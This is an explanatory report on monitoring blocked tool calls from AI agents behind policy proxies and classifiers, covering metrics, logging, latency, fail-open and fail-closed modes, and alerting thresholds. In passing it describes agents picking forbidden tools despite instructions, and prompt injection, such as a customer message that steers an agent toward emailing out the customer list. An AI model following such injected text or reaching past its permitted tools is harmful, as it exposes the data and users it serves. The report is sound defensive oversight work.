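# Blocked requests as a security signal in AI agent deployments: what to measure, when to alert and where to set thresholds

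## How a policy proxy blocks an agent's request

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. Each tool call is one request to do something outside the model, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Many organisations now route these calls through a policy proxy, a service that checks each call against rules or a classifier before it runs. If a call fails the check, the proxy stops it from running. This is called a block, or a "denial" in some products and logs. Security teams have long monitored refused logins and network connections for signs of an intruder. Blocks seem like the natural equivalent for agents, but practitioners disagree about how much attention they deserve.

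Large vendors now sell such checks or include them as standard. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its version to all customers in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the rules are kept outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without touching the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August a classifier would review the coding agent's tool calls by default for most individual and team subscribers. The classifier is a second AI model that judges the first one's actions. It does the same job as a policy proxy, but it is part of the agent's own software and needs no separate server.

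Telling a model which tools are off limits doesn't reliably keep it from choosing them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed to draw them towards a forbidden tool. Even with an explicit list of permitted tools in their instructions, the models picked a forbidden one in 4% to 37% of tasks, depending on the model. The best models of late 2026 may well do better, since all three are small by current standards and the test forced them to choose some tool. An instruction not to call a tool is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because an attacker can hide competing instructions in content the agent reads and divert it from its user's task.

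### The path of one call

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a $450 refund. The model can't move money itself. To grant the refund, it outputs a structured message, which the software around it passes on. The message often follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call is little more than the tool's name and a set of arguments, here an order number and an amount.

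The proxy may have already narrowed the choice of tools before the agent calls one. An agent usually begins by asking which tools exist, and AWS's gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always refuse. A tool stays on the list if the rules permit it in even one situation, so AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* warns that a call to a listed tool may still fail. Uppala's proxy also filters the list, then checks each call, because a model can invent a tool name or pick one up from injected text.

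Next the proxy has to establish who is asking. In AWS's system, the gateway reads the user's name and role from a signed token that arrives with the call. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model cannot hallucinate or alter what is in the token, but the model supplies the refund amount, which could be anything. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which every message from a user carries a cryptographic signature, valid for 300 seconds by default, and every tool call has to point back to the latest verified message.

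The caller's identity doesn't show which session a call belongs to, where a session is one continuous run of one agent on one task. MCP has no protocol-level session. AWS's gateway doesn't create one either, so the calling software must generate a session identifier and send it with every request. Without that identifier, an operator can still count blocks by user or by hour, but will struggle to tell ten blocks in one run from ten blocks spread across ten runs.

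The proxy then decides whether to allow the request. A rule engine compares the identity, tool and arguments with a written policy, and always gives the same answer for the same input. A classifier can consider context that no rule mentions, but it can also make errors that no rule would. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code combines the two. Rules settle most of the actions they match. Most file reads, and most edits in the working folder, then go through without review, and the classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the tool results, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly.

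*Sapien* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work and the proxy enforces that policy on every call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third outcome to allow and block, in which the proxy sends lawful but consequential actions to a person for review.

If the proxy allows the refund, it forwards the call and passes back the result. If it blocks the refund, the tool never runs and the agent gets an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error, and the choice affects whether the model sees the refusal. A tool error comes back as an ordinary result, which the model reads. A protocol error goes to the software around the model. According to MCP's developer guide *Errors*, the model never sees a protocol error, though the MCP specification lets the software pass it on. AWS sends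 its blocks as tool errors, with a reason such as "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". Kodathala chose protocol errors so that the software cannot mistake a refusal for a result.

A model that is told about a block usually tries something else, and designers generally want it to. *Sapien* returns the denial to the agent so that the agent can correct itself. Claude Code mostly gives its model only the words "Blocked by classifier", and the model tries another approach. A harmless agent with one mistaken idea can therefore be blocked several times in a row.

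Last, the proxy records its decision. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), keeps an append-only log of policy decisions alongside the tasks and calls they belong to. Kodathala's gateway links each entry to the previous one by a cryptographic hash, which makes later tampering detectable. Everyday products keep less complete records. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* describes a gateway that filters the traffic between agents and models. When Amazon's Bedrock service applies the filter on Redpanda's behalf, the audit log does not attribute the block to the filter, so the operator has to look for it in the request's transcript.

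### Default-deny and "forbid wins"

AWS's rules are written statements in a language called Cedar, and each one either permits or forbids something. Two rules for the shop's refund agent, boiled down from AWS's own examples, might look like this:

```
permit a refund   when the caller is refund-agent and the amount is under $500
forbid a refund   when the order is more than 90 days old
```

AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the proxy combines permit and forbid rules. The proxy is default-deny, so it blocks any call that no rule permits. It allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules.

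The proxy allows a $450 refund on last week's order. A $620 refund on the same order matches neither rule, so the proxy blocks it even though no rule forbids large refunds. A $450 refund on an order from last year matches both rules, and the proxy blocks it too.

SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a gateway that checks rules from top to bottom and applies the first that matches. Moving a rule up the list can therefore change the number of blocks, even if no rule is reworded. New customers start with a rule that allows everything. A customer who leaves that rule in place may see no blocks for months, even if their agents are behaving badly.

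Default-deny is the safer setting, but it makes blocks harder to interpret, since a call may be blocked only because the rule writer never thought of that case. Kodathala saw this on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in an agent's work. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. This was a false block, meaning a block of a call that was harmless and within the agent's task.

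Before enforcing a new rule, operators can look for false blocks by running it in log-only mode, in which the proxy evaluates the rule and records the outcome but lets the call through. AWS offers such a mode for a whole set of rules. The policy proxy AIP has one too, but according to AIP's *Error Codes*, it still enforces rate limits, identity checks and a list of protected files.

### Why the proxy refuses a call

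A proxy can refuse a request for reasons other than a forbidden action. The table lists six causes of refusal, with the replies that some of these products send. The three-digit numbers are HTTP status codes, which web services use to report the result of a request.

| Cause | Example | Reply to the caller |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit rule, or the lack of one that permits the call | The refund is for $620 | 403 from AWS; "Forbidden" from AIP |
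| A classifier's judgement | An upload looks like a leak of company data | "Blocked by classifier" in Anthropic's Claude Code |
| A rate limit | The agent makes an eleventh call in a minute when the limit is ten | 429 from AWS; "Rate Limited" from AIP |
| Failed authentication | The agent's token has expired | 401 from AWS; "Token invalid" from AIP |
| Malformed arguments | The amount arrives as words where the tool expects a number | 400 from AWS |
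| No answer from the policy service | The rule engine fails, or the classifier is overloaded | 500 from AWS; 502 from Redpanda |

Only the first two rows describe a decision about the action the agent requested. An expired token is a routine maintenance problem unless somebody stole or forged it. Agents tend to correct malformed arguments themselves. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers moved these from protocol errors to tool errors, and according to the proposal for that change, models should need fewer retries once they can read what they got wrong. If a proxy can ask a person for approval, a seventh cause is that the person declined or never replied. AIP stops waiting after 60 seconds and records a timeout separately from a refusal.

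The last row is the easiest to misread. When a proxy cannot reach a decision, cautious designs "fail closed", meaning they refuse the call. Redpanda does this. So does Claude Code when its classifier returns no usable verdict, and Anthropic notes that such a refusal does not appear in the user's list of recently denied actions. During an outage, an operator can therefore see many refusals that the agents did not cause. Even people who know the product can misread a single error. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, Jinno describes attaching AWS's rules to an existing gateway, getting an error, and at first taking it for an ordinary block. Only the error type showed that the evaluation itself had failed.

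An operator also can't rely on error codes alone to identify why a request was blocked. Error -32001 means "Forbidden" in AIP, but an AWS log entry uses it for an invalid token. AIP's "Forbidden" also covers both a tool that is off limits and a permitted tool whose arguments failed a check. To count blocks by cause, an operator has to work out which replies correspond to which cause for each product. Below, "block" means a decision by the proxy based on a rule or a classifier's judgement, unless the text names another cause.

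### From blocks to alerts

A proxy can block a request without notifying anyone, whereas an alert is a message sent to someone who is expected to act on it. Blocks and alerts can go wrong separately. A false block stops one legitimate call by an agent, which may deny a customer a refund. A false alarm, an alert raised when there was no attack or other dangerous behaviour, wastes someone's time, and after enough false alarms that person becomes less willing to check. The opposite failure is a missed attack, one that triggered no alert.

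The base rate is the share of all sessions that are really under attack or misbehaving. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and it depends heavily on the base rate. When nearly every session is harmless, even a careful rule can produce mostly false alarms, because so many harmless sessions could set it off. Benchmark results need caution for the same reason. On AgentDojo, nearly all of Kodathala's blocks were real attacks, but a benchmark's designers decide how many attacks to include, and most of a real shop's customers are not attackers.

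Suppose an online shop runs 2,000 agent sessions a day, each with 50 tool calls, for a total of 100,000 calls. Its policy proxy falsely blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, or about 400 a day. On the same day, prompt injection hijacks two sessions, in which the agent starts to follow instructions hidden in a customer's message. Those two sessions may add a handful of blocks to the 400, or none if the rules permit everything the attacker wants to do.

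Practitioners disagree about what the shop can conclude from any one of those blocks and who should act on it. Some would have a person investigate every block, because a forbidden request already shows that something is wrong. Others consider a blocked call dealt with and want alerts only for harm the proxy failed to prevent. Some would use a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts a session after a set number of blocks. Others would give single blocks little weight and judge the whole sequence of actions in a session, including those the proxy allowed.

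## The counts and latencies to record

Whichever of these practices the shop adopts, it needs to record how many calls its proxy blocked and why, how many sessions those calls came from, and how long each decision took. Some of this belongs in metrics, which are running numbers that a monitoring system collects at regular intervals, and some in logs, which have a separate entry for each call. Metrics take few enough resources to watch all day, while logs hold the detail that an investigator needs afterwards.

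### Counters, gauges and histograms

Proxies mostly export three types of metric. Arbiter's *Monitoring & Metrics* lists examples of all three for a proxy between agents and MCP servers, which provide the tools. Arbiter publishes its metrics in the format of Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system.

A counter only goes up, until a restart resets it to zero. Arbiter adds one to `requests_total` for every request and labels each count with the decision, which is "allow", "deny" or "escalate". The total isn't very informative by itself, so a monitoring system subtracts an earlier reading from a later one. If the count of denials is 8,400 at 10:00 and 8,430 at 10:05, the proxy blocked 30 requests in five minutes. Dividing 30 by the total number of requests in those five minutes gives the block rate.

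A gauge is a metric that can go up or down. Arbiter's `active_sessions` gauge helps put a count of blocked requests in proportion, since 30 blocks are more striking with ten sessions open than with a thousand.

A histogram sorts measurements into ranges, called buckets, and counts how many fall into each. Arbiter keeps one for the total time of a request and another for the time spent waiting for the tool, with buckets from 5 milliseconds (ms) to 10 seconds. Histograms take up little space, but they hide differences within a bucket. If blocked calls take 1 ms today and 4 ms tomorrow, both land in Arbiter's lowest bucket, and the operator can't see that decisions now take four times as long.

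The shop would want at least these measures:

| Measure | Question it answers | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls by decision | What share of calls does the proxy block? | Counter |
| Blocks by rule, tool, agent and reason | What is behind a rise in blocks? | Counters with a few labels each |
| Sessions with at least one block | Do the blocks come from a few runs or from many? | Log, or a counter that goes up at a session's first block |
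| Distinct blocked actions | How many different things did agents try to do? | Log |
| Log-only blocks | What would a new rule block if the proxy enforced it? | Counter, separate from real blocks |
| Policy errors and timeouts | How often does the proxy fail to reach a decision? | Counter |
| Calls let through because the policy service failed | How many calls ran unchecked? | Counter, with a log entry for each call |
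| Decision time and tool time | Is the check slow, or the tool? | Two histograms |

The number of sessions with blocks is easy to leave out because the proxy handles calls, not sessions. But at the same 0.4% block rate, the shop's 400 false blocks a day could come from 400 sessions with one block each, a fifth of all its sessions, or from four sessions with a hundred blocks each.

### Why session identifiers belong in logs

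A monitoring system stores a separate series of numbers for every combination of label values, so labeling every metric with everything the proxy knows about a call creates too many series. With ten agents, 20 tools and two possible decisions, the shop has at most 400 series. If it adds the session identifier as a label, each of its 2,000 daily sessions starts new series. At five tools per session, that adds at least 10,000 series a day, nearly all of which stop changing within minutes. The extra series slow down queries and fill up memory, and some hosted services charge for each one.

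Customer names, order numbers and free-text error messages cause the same problem. The reason for a block works as a label only if it comes from a short fixed list, such as "forbidden", "no matching permit" and "classifier".

AWS divides the data in much the same way. According to its *AgentCore generated gateway observability data*, the gateway's metrics are labelled by operation, protocol, method, gateway and tool. The details of individual calls go into logs and traces, where shared identifiers connect the entries for each request. To count sessions with at least one block, the shop would have to group its log entries by session identifier.

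### What existing proxies export

Each of these products counts slightly different things. Arbiter has one counter for requests by decision and another for calls by tool, but neither records both. An operator can see, for example, that the proxy blocked 30 calls and that agents called the refund tool 200 times, but has to open the audit log to find out how many refund calls the proxy blocked. Arbiter also recommends the log for checking whether a high denial rate comes from overly strict rules or a misbehaving agent.

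arbitus, another proxy for MCP, labels its main counter by agent and outcome. The sample output in arbitus' *Observability* has 12 allowed calls, three blocked and two "shadowed" for an agent called cursor. "Shadowed" appears to be the product's word for log-only blocks. If so, those two calls ran, and the agent's block rate is three out of 17, or 18%. An operator who added them to the blocks would get 29%.

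AWS has a fuller set of log-only measures. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* gives five metrics:

| AWS metric | What it records |
|---|---|
| `LogOnlyMatches` | Requests on which a log-only rule fired |
| `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` | Requests on which enforcing that rule would have changed the decision |
| `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete` | Evaluations of log-only rules that did not finish |
| `ConfidenceScore` | The score a classifier gave to a request that matched a log-only rule |
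| `ConfidenceThreshold` | The score set as the limit in that rule |

Only the flips show what a new rule would add. Suppose the shop, which permits refunds under $500, tries out a log-only rule that forbids refunds above $400. A $620 refund matches the new rule, but the decision doesn't flip because the proxy already blocks it. A $450 refund matches and flips the decision from allow to block.

Adding up flips can overstate the effect of new rules, because AWS tests each log-only rule separately against the rules already in force. If two new rules would each block the same refund, AWS records a flip for each. A flip can also mean that a new permit rule would let through a call that the proxy now blocks.

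For enforced rules, AWS's *Gateway details* describes charts of "allow" and "deny" decisions over time and for each policy, alongside the enforcement mode. The mode matters because in log-only mode, a call marked "deny" may still have run. AWS draws these charts from a sample of traces, so a handful of blocks may not appear in them.

The dashboard in SecureAuth's *Monitor activity* counts tool timeouts and failures as errors and reports policy blocks separately. It also lists the tools with the most blocks. By contrast, AWS's gateway metric `UserErrors` includes every response with a 4xx status code except 429, so it counts a 403 for a forbidden refund together with a 401 for an expired token.

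SecureAuth's arrangement seems better for most operators because engineers on call watch the error count for signs that something is broken. If that count includes blocks, a strict new rule looks like an outage, and blocks can mask a real one.

### Thirteen ways for a call to end

"Allowed", "blocked" and "error" still don't cover every call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sorts the ways a call can end into 13 classes. A harness is the software around a model that carries out its tool calls. Joshi took the classes from the code of one harness, Joshi's own desktop application.

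| Ending | Cause | Did the tool run? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The tool returned a result | Yes |
| Failed | The tool reported an error | Yes |
| Malformed call | The arguments were unreadable, or the tool was unknown or not yet loaded | No |
| Refused by a limit | The run had used up its calls, time or money | No |
| Refused by an extension | An add-on vetoed the call | No |
| Refused by mode | The user's chosen mode does not allow the action | No |
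| Refused by a guard | A built-in check stopped the call, for example as a repeat | No |
| Refused by permission | A rule, a safety check or a person turned the call down | No |
| Closed unanswered | The run stopped while an approval was pending | No |
| Interrupted | The run stopped before or during the call | Perhaps in part |
| Discarded | The harness threw away the model's reply and asked for another | Perhaps |
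| Reply lost | The model's reply broke off, or hit a limit, before the call started | No |
| Unknown | The software crashed before it recorded a result | Unknown |

A call counts as blocked here only if an extension, a mode, a guard or a permission refused it. Permission refusals include a person's "no". An operator who counts every call that didn't run as a block will also include calls stopped by crashes, cancelled sessions and spending limits.

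In Joshi's scheme, every call gets exactly one ending, matched to the call by its identifier, so the operator can check that the number of endings equals the number of calls. Joshi also describes a matching error that can occur when agents make several calls at once, as they often do. If the software pairs results with calls in the order the calls started, and the second call finishes first, it attaches the second call's result to the first call. A block on an email could then appear in the log as a block on a file read.

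A tool can keep running after a stop is recorded. In 15 of 88 test runs of Joshi's harness, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the program exited. These are one developer's tests of one product, so the rate may be very different elsewhere, but the possibility is a good reason to record "interrupted" separately from "blocked".

### Attempts and distinct actions

Agents tend to try again after a block, so blocked calls can far outnumber the things they were trying to do. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues measured this gap in November in *LEANGUARD* (2026). Their proxy, also called LEANGUARD, checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They ran five fairly small Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. In one condition, an agent learned only that its blocked call had not run. In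 another, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

| Models and condition | Blocked calls | Distinct blocked actions | Calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no reason given | 271 | 141 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, reason given | 144 | 104 | 1.4 |
| All five models, no reason given | 983 | 620 | 1.6 |
| All five models, reason given | 719 | 526 | 1.4 |

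Under the same rules, giving Qwen3.5-2B the reason for a block cut blocked calls by 47% but distinct blocked actions by only 26%. An operator who watched only the count of blocked calls could mistake a better error message for a large improvement in the agents' behaviour, or a vaguer one for the start of an attack.

One block early in a task can cause many more. Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents that includes harmless tasks for comparison. In the medical tasks, the proxy refused to let agents register a patient, so most of their later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. That one missing permission accounts for most of the 36,511 calls the proxy stopped in the harmless medical tasks. The proxy stopped 15,291 calls in the harmless tasks of six other fields combined.

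To count distinct actions, the operator has to decide when two calls are the same. Suppose a shop's refund agent asks for $620 on one order four times and then tries $510. These five attempts count as two distinct actions if calls must have the same tool and exactly the same arguments to match, but as one if they only need the same tool and order. The strict definition inflates the count when an agent keeps making small changes. Matching on the tool alone is too loose, because emails to ten different addresses would count as one action. For the shop, matching on the tool plus the order or recipient seems reasonable. The log should keep the full arguments, or a fingerprint of each argument, so that the shop can change the definition later.

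Reasons deserve the same care. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls on the customer-service tasks, but only 1,613 of those were policy denials. Another 17 had arguments in the wrong form, and 72 came from faults in the software that supplies the policy with facts. Sankar and colleagues then sorted the 1,613 denials by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use a tool from its own set | 534 |
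| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the arguments | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Give up, because the policy does not allow the action | 153 |

Fewer than one in ten of the 1,613 denials were for something the agent should not have been doing at all, which the total alone does not show.

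Counts by rule can also add up to more than the number of blocks, because one call may break several rules. The counts in Sankar and colleagues' five categories of failure add up to 2,004, but they cover only 1,630 distinct calls. The shop should therefore take its total from the counter of decisions and use the counts by rule only to see which rules are active.

### Decision time and tool time

The time a call takes has two main parts: decision time, which is how long the proxy takes to allow or block the call, and tool time, which is how long the tool takes to do its work. They change for different reasons, and if the shop records only the total, it can't tell a slow payment system from a slow policy check.

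AWS publishes `Duration` for the whole request, `TargetExecutionTime` for the tool, and `Latency` for the wait until the reply begins. Arbiter suggests calculating its own overhead by subtracting the median tool time from the median total time, and reports that the result is typically under 5 ms. But a blocked call has a total time and no tool time, so if more than half of all calls are blocked, the median total can drop below the median tool time, making the calculated overhead negative.

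Averages hide slow calls, so engineers usually report percentiles. Half of all calls finish within the p50, or median, 95% within the p95, and 99% within the p99. At 100,000 calls a day, a thousand of the shop's calls take longer than the p99. If each session has 50 calls and these slow ones occur at random, about 40% of sessions include at least one.

Uppala timed each stage of a proxy over 1,000 requests for a list of tools, on a single machine. The figures are in milliseconds.

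| Stage | p50 | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the agent's token | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Work out which tools the agent may see | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Fetch the tools from the database | 1.385 | 2.391 | 4.282 |
| Filter the list again | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.092 |
| Format the reply | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.067 |
| Total | 1.523 | 2.521 | 4.426 |

The database accounts for about nine-tenths of the median latency. The authorisation step takes 0.002 ms, so simplifying the rules would not make the proxy noticeably faster. Adding the stages' percentiles does not give the percentile for the total. The five p95 figures in the table sum to 2.580 ms, more than the total's p95 of 2.521 ms, because the stages are not all slow on the same requests.

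Rule-based checks on the calls themselves are also fast. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a proxy that checks for updates that widen what a tool can do after a user has approved it. The proxy adds 0.47 ms to an ordinary call. Deciding whether to accept a changed tool takes a median of 22 ms, but the p99 is 2.6 seconds and the slowest decision took 10.5 seconds. The proxy holds up other calls while it decides. It makes this decision only once for each change to a tool, so users may rarely notice the delay, but someone who looked only at the median would not expect a ten-second pause.

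Latency also depends on where it is measured. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a proxy called FORGE with 32 agents running at once. The median decision took 0.19 ms measured at the proxy and 0.72 ms measured at the agent, where the figure includes sending the request and processing the answer. Both times were much shorter than the time the agents spent reasoning. On customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average running time by less than 7%.

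A check that relies on a language model is much slower. Uppala puts a typical model response at 500 ms to 30 seconds, and even the low end is about a thousand times SchemaCaps' overhead on an ordinary call. A small classifier that returns a one-word verdict may be quicker, but an operator who uses one should give it its own histogram, or its times will obscure those of the rules. Log-only checks should be timed too. AWS evaluates log-only rules before it returns the reply, so a slow one may delay a call it cannot block.

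### How blocks can make a system look faster

A proxy can usually block a call much faster than a tool can carry one out. Suppose an allowed call takes 100 ms and a blocked call takes 5 ms. With a block rate of 1%, the average latency is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 5, or about 99 ms. If the block rate rises to 50%, the average drops to 52.5 ms, so latency appears to improve even though half of the agents' calls are failing.

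Percentiles don't solve this. At a block rate of 60%, the p50 is 5 ms but the p99 is still 100 ms, so an alert for slow calls would not fire. Other quick refusals have the same effect. After repeated failures, arbitus temporarily stops contacting a broken tool server and immediately returns a 503 error, so calls get faster while the tool is down. Labeling the histograms by decision solves the problem by recording latency separately for blocked, failed and allowed calls.

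Blocked requests may make the customer wait longer. If a task needs 20 successful calls and the proxy blocks each one once before the agent gets it right, the calls take 2.1 seconds in total instead of 2. But the model also has to respond 20 extra times, which adds ten seconds at half a second per response.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the delay from blocked requests when they tested FORGE on a group of agents that look for evidence of drugs' effects and must obtain approval before reading official drug labels. The agents tended to skip the approval, so the proxy blocked them. They then got approval and tried again. They reached the right answer in every run, with or without the proxy, but the average run took 67.3 seconds with it and 59.4 without. The 15 runs contained 40 blocks, so each block added about three seconds, thousands of times longer than FORGE's typical decision. Time per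 completed task is therefore worth recording alongside time per call.

### Failing open and failing closed

A proxy that can't reach a decision can fail closed and block the call, which protects the tools but can halt the agents. It can also fail open and let the call through unchecked, so the agents keep working.

The two settings have opposite effects on the count of refusals. Suppose the shop's policy service is down for half an hour, during which its agents make about 2,080 calls. If the proxy fails closed, it refuses all of them, which is five times its usual number of blocks for a whole day, so somebody will notice. If the proxy fails open, all 2,080 calls run unchecked, and the block count falls only by the eight or so false blocks it would otherwise have made, too few to see on a chart of daily blocks.

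A proxy that fails open therefore needs a separate counter for the calls it lets through unchecked. Neither Arbiter nor arbitus lists one. The setting can differ by tool. The shop might fail closed for refunds and fail open for reading its public product catalogue, where an unchecked call can do little harm.

A rule can also fail open while the policy service is running normally. The shop forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. If an order's date is missing, a carelessly written check for "more than 90 days old" comes out false, and the refund goes through. The error counter doesn't increase because nothing has crashed. Sankar and colleagues designed LEANGUARD to treat missing or malformed facts as an error and refuse the call. The drawback is that this approach can also block routine work. On DTap, LEANGUARD stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and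 almost half were general shell commands, which programmers' agents use all the time.

Out-of-date rules are another failure that is easy to miss. arbitus reloads its rules from disk every 30 seconds. If it can't load a new version, it keeps the old one and increments `arbitus_config_reload_failures_total`. The proxy keeps making decisions and its block count looks normal, but the new rules are not in force. When a new rule blocks nothing on its first day, the operator should check that counter before concluding that there was nothing to block.

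## Two opposed views: investigate every block, or only what got through

Suppose the shop's counters all work and show 400 blocks for yesterday, and somebody has to decide whether to investigate them. People who work in intrusion detection, which means spotting break-ins, tend to treat a blocked request as a clue. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, would more likely see 400 problems that software has already handled.

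### The case for investigating every block

The argument for investigating every block assumes a default-deny policy. If the rules permit everything an agent needs for its work and nothing else, a harmless agent has little reason to run into them. PolicyLayer, a company that sells a policy proxy, makes this argument in *What is a Policy Violation Event?*, which calls blocks in a well-configured system "rare and significant". It lists four possible causes: prompt injection, a misconfigured agent, a stolen credential, or a legitimate case that the policy's author didn't foresee. Each requires someone to act, even if only to correct a rule.

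Investigating blocks also lets a team respond to an attack before data is stolen rather than after. Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions to email the customer list to an outside address, and the proxy blocks the email. No data has left, but the hostile message is still in the agent's context, and the agent can still use every tool its rules permit. An investigator who looks now can stop the session, read the message and search for other sessions that received it.

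The origin of the request matters too. Automated programs probe every company's firewall all day, so a refused connection from the internet means little. But an agent works with the company's own credentials, so a blocked attempt to email out the customer list may mean an attacker is already past the outer defences.

The idea of learning from refusals goes back to the beginnings of intrusion detection. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) is based on the hypothesis that break-ins involve abnormal use of a system. Each audit record names a user, an action and an object, and has a field for exceptions such as a refused write. Software counts events such as failed passwords, refused reads and attempts to run forbidden programs, then compares the counts with a fixed limit or past behaviour. More than ten failed passwords in a short time, for example, would suggest an attempted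 break-in. This only partly supports investigating every block, since Denning judged most refusals by their number. But Denning thought a limit of one might be appropriate for highly sensitive programs.

Cloud security benchmarks apply a limit of one much more widely. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes configuration standards, recommends that AWS customers create an alarm for unauthorised API calls, which are requests that AWS refuses because the caller lacks permission. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L2* shows that the recommendation is still in the current benchmark. Tenable's *4.1 Ensure unauthorized API calls are monitored* reproduces the settings from an earlier version, in which a single unauthorised call within five minutes sets off the alarm.

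That version also warns that ordinary browsing can trigger the alarm, because AWS's web console requests optional information as people browse and carries on if AWS refuses it. It suggests that organisations consider giving users more read access "solely to reduce the number of alerts", and then review what those users can now see. A noisy alarm can therefore lead an organisation to loosen the permissions that the alarm was meant to protect. AWS rates the lack of such an alarm as a low-severity problem.

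The same setting would work badly for the shop. If its 400 false blocks fall at random through the day, about three-quarters of five-minute periods contain at least one. An alarm that sends a message only when it switches on would then send about 54 a day. Worse, a block caused by a real attack would usually produce no new message, because the alarm would already be on.

### The case for alerting only on harm

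PolicyLayer also makes the opposite point in *What is a Policy Violation?*, which describes blocks as "the system working as intended". The shop loses money on fraudulent refunds that its proxy allows, not on refunds it blocks, so an investigator with one free hour might do better to spend it looking for fraud among the allowed refunds.

Site reliability engineers reason similarly about failures. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, Ewaschuk advises them to alert on symptoms that users notice rather than on causes. Users care whether their queries fail, not whether a database server is down. An alert on failed queries catches a server outage that affects users, as well as causes nobody thought of, and it doesn't fire if a spare server takes over. For the shop, a refund paid to a fraudster is a symptom, while a forbidden refund request that the proxy blocked is only a potential cause.

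Ewaschuk's essay became the basis for Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on when to page someone, which means sending an alert that interrupts or wakes a particular person. A page should be urgent and actionable, and it should require a thoughtful response that a machine couldn't carry out. A routine block doesn't meet the last condition, because the proxy has already responded.

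People also have limited attention. Ewaschuk can react urgently only a few times a day, and calls an alert broken if it is wrong more than half the time. Google reports that the team behind Bigtable, a storage system, received emails as the service approached its performance limit and pages when it crossed it. Engineers spent so much time sorting through these alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. The team switched off the emails and temporarily relaxed the limit, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

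Akamai advertises agent security findings that show whether an attack succeeded and flag the problematic exchange. Its product also records blocks, and Akamai doesn't argue for ignoring them. But a customer who can sort attacks by outcome will probably start with the ones that worked.

The best evidence for this side comes from research on security analysts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised alarms with no security event behind them, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

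Most of those alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule matches what its author intended but the activity is legitimate. For instance, a rule that detects old versions of Java will fire on the many companies that knowingly run them. A false alarm in the stricter sense has no security event behind it. One interviewee had a customer that seemed to sell folding side tables called "drop tables". Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

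Harmless behavior can also trigger blocks. If the shop's agent requests a refund before it has identified the customer, the proxy correctly blocks the call, and the agent then identifies the customer and tries again. An investigator would find nothing to fix in either the rule or the agent. Better rules won't get rid of such blocks, which weakens the claim that blocks are rare in a well-configured system.

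Too many alarms can also lead people to dismiss a real one. In 2013 attackers broke into the US retailer Target to steal customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function, so the alarm was about malware that had got through.

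### Evidence from one security team

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how many alerts came from true attacks. They worked with the nine-person security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois with more than 17,000 users. The table sorts 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

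| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even the 1,114 alerts in the top row don't amount to many attacks, since 1,101 of them came from a single break-in.

During this period the centre had a router that automatically blocked some suspicious addresses. This router is the closest parallel to a policy proxy, and it handled 6.5 million of the alerts. Yang and colleagues traced 39% of those to benign triggers and counted the rest as attack attempts. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 of the 578 days, was an undocumented test scanner that a member of the security team had set up. The centre could not have investigated every block, because the alerts that the router did not handle already came to nearly 14,000 a day.

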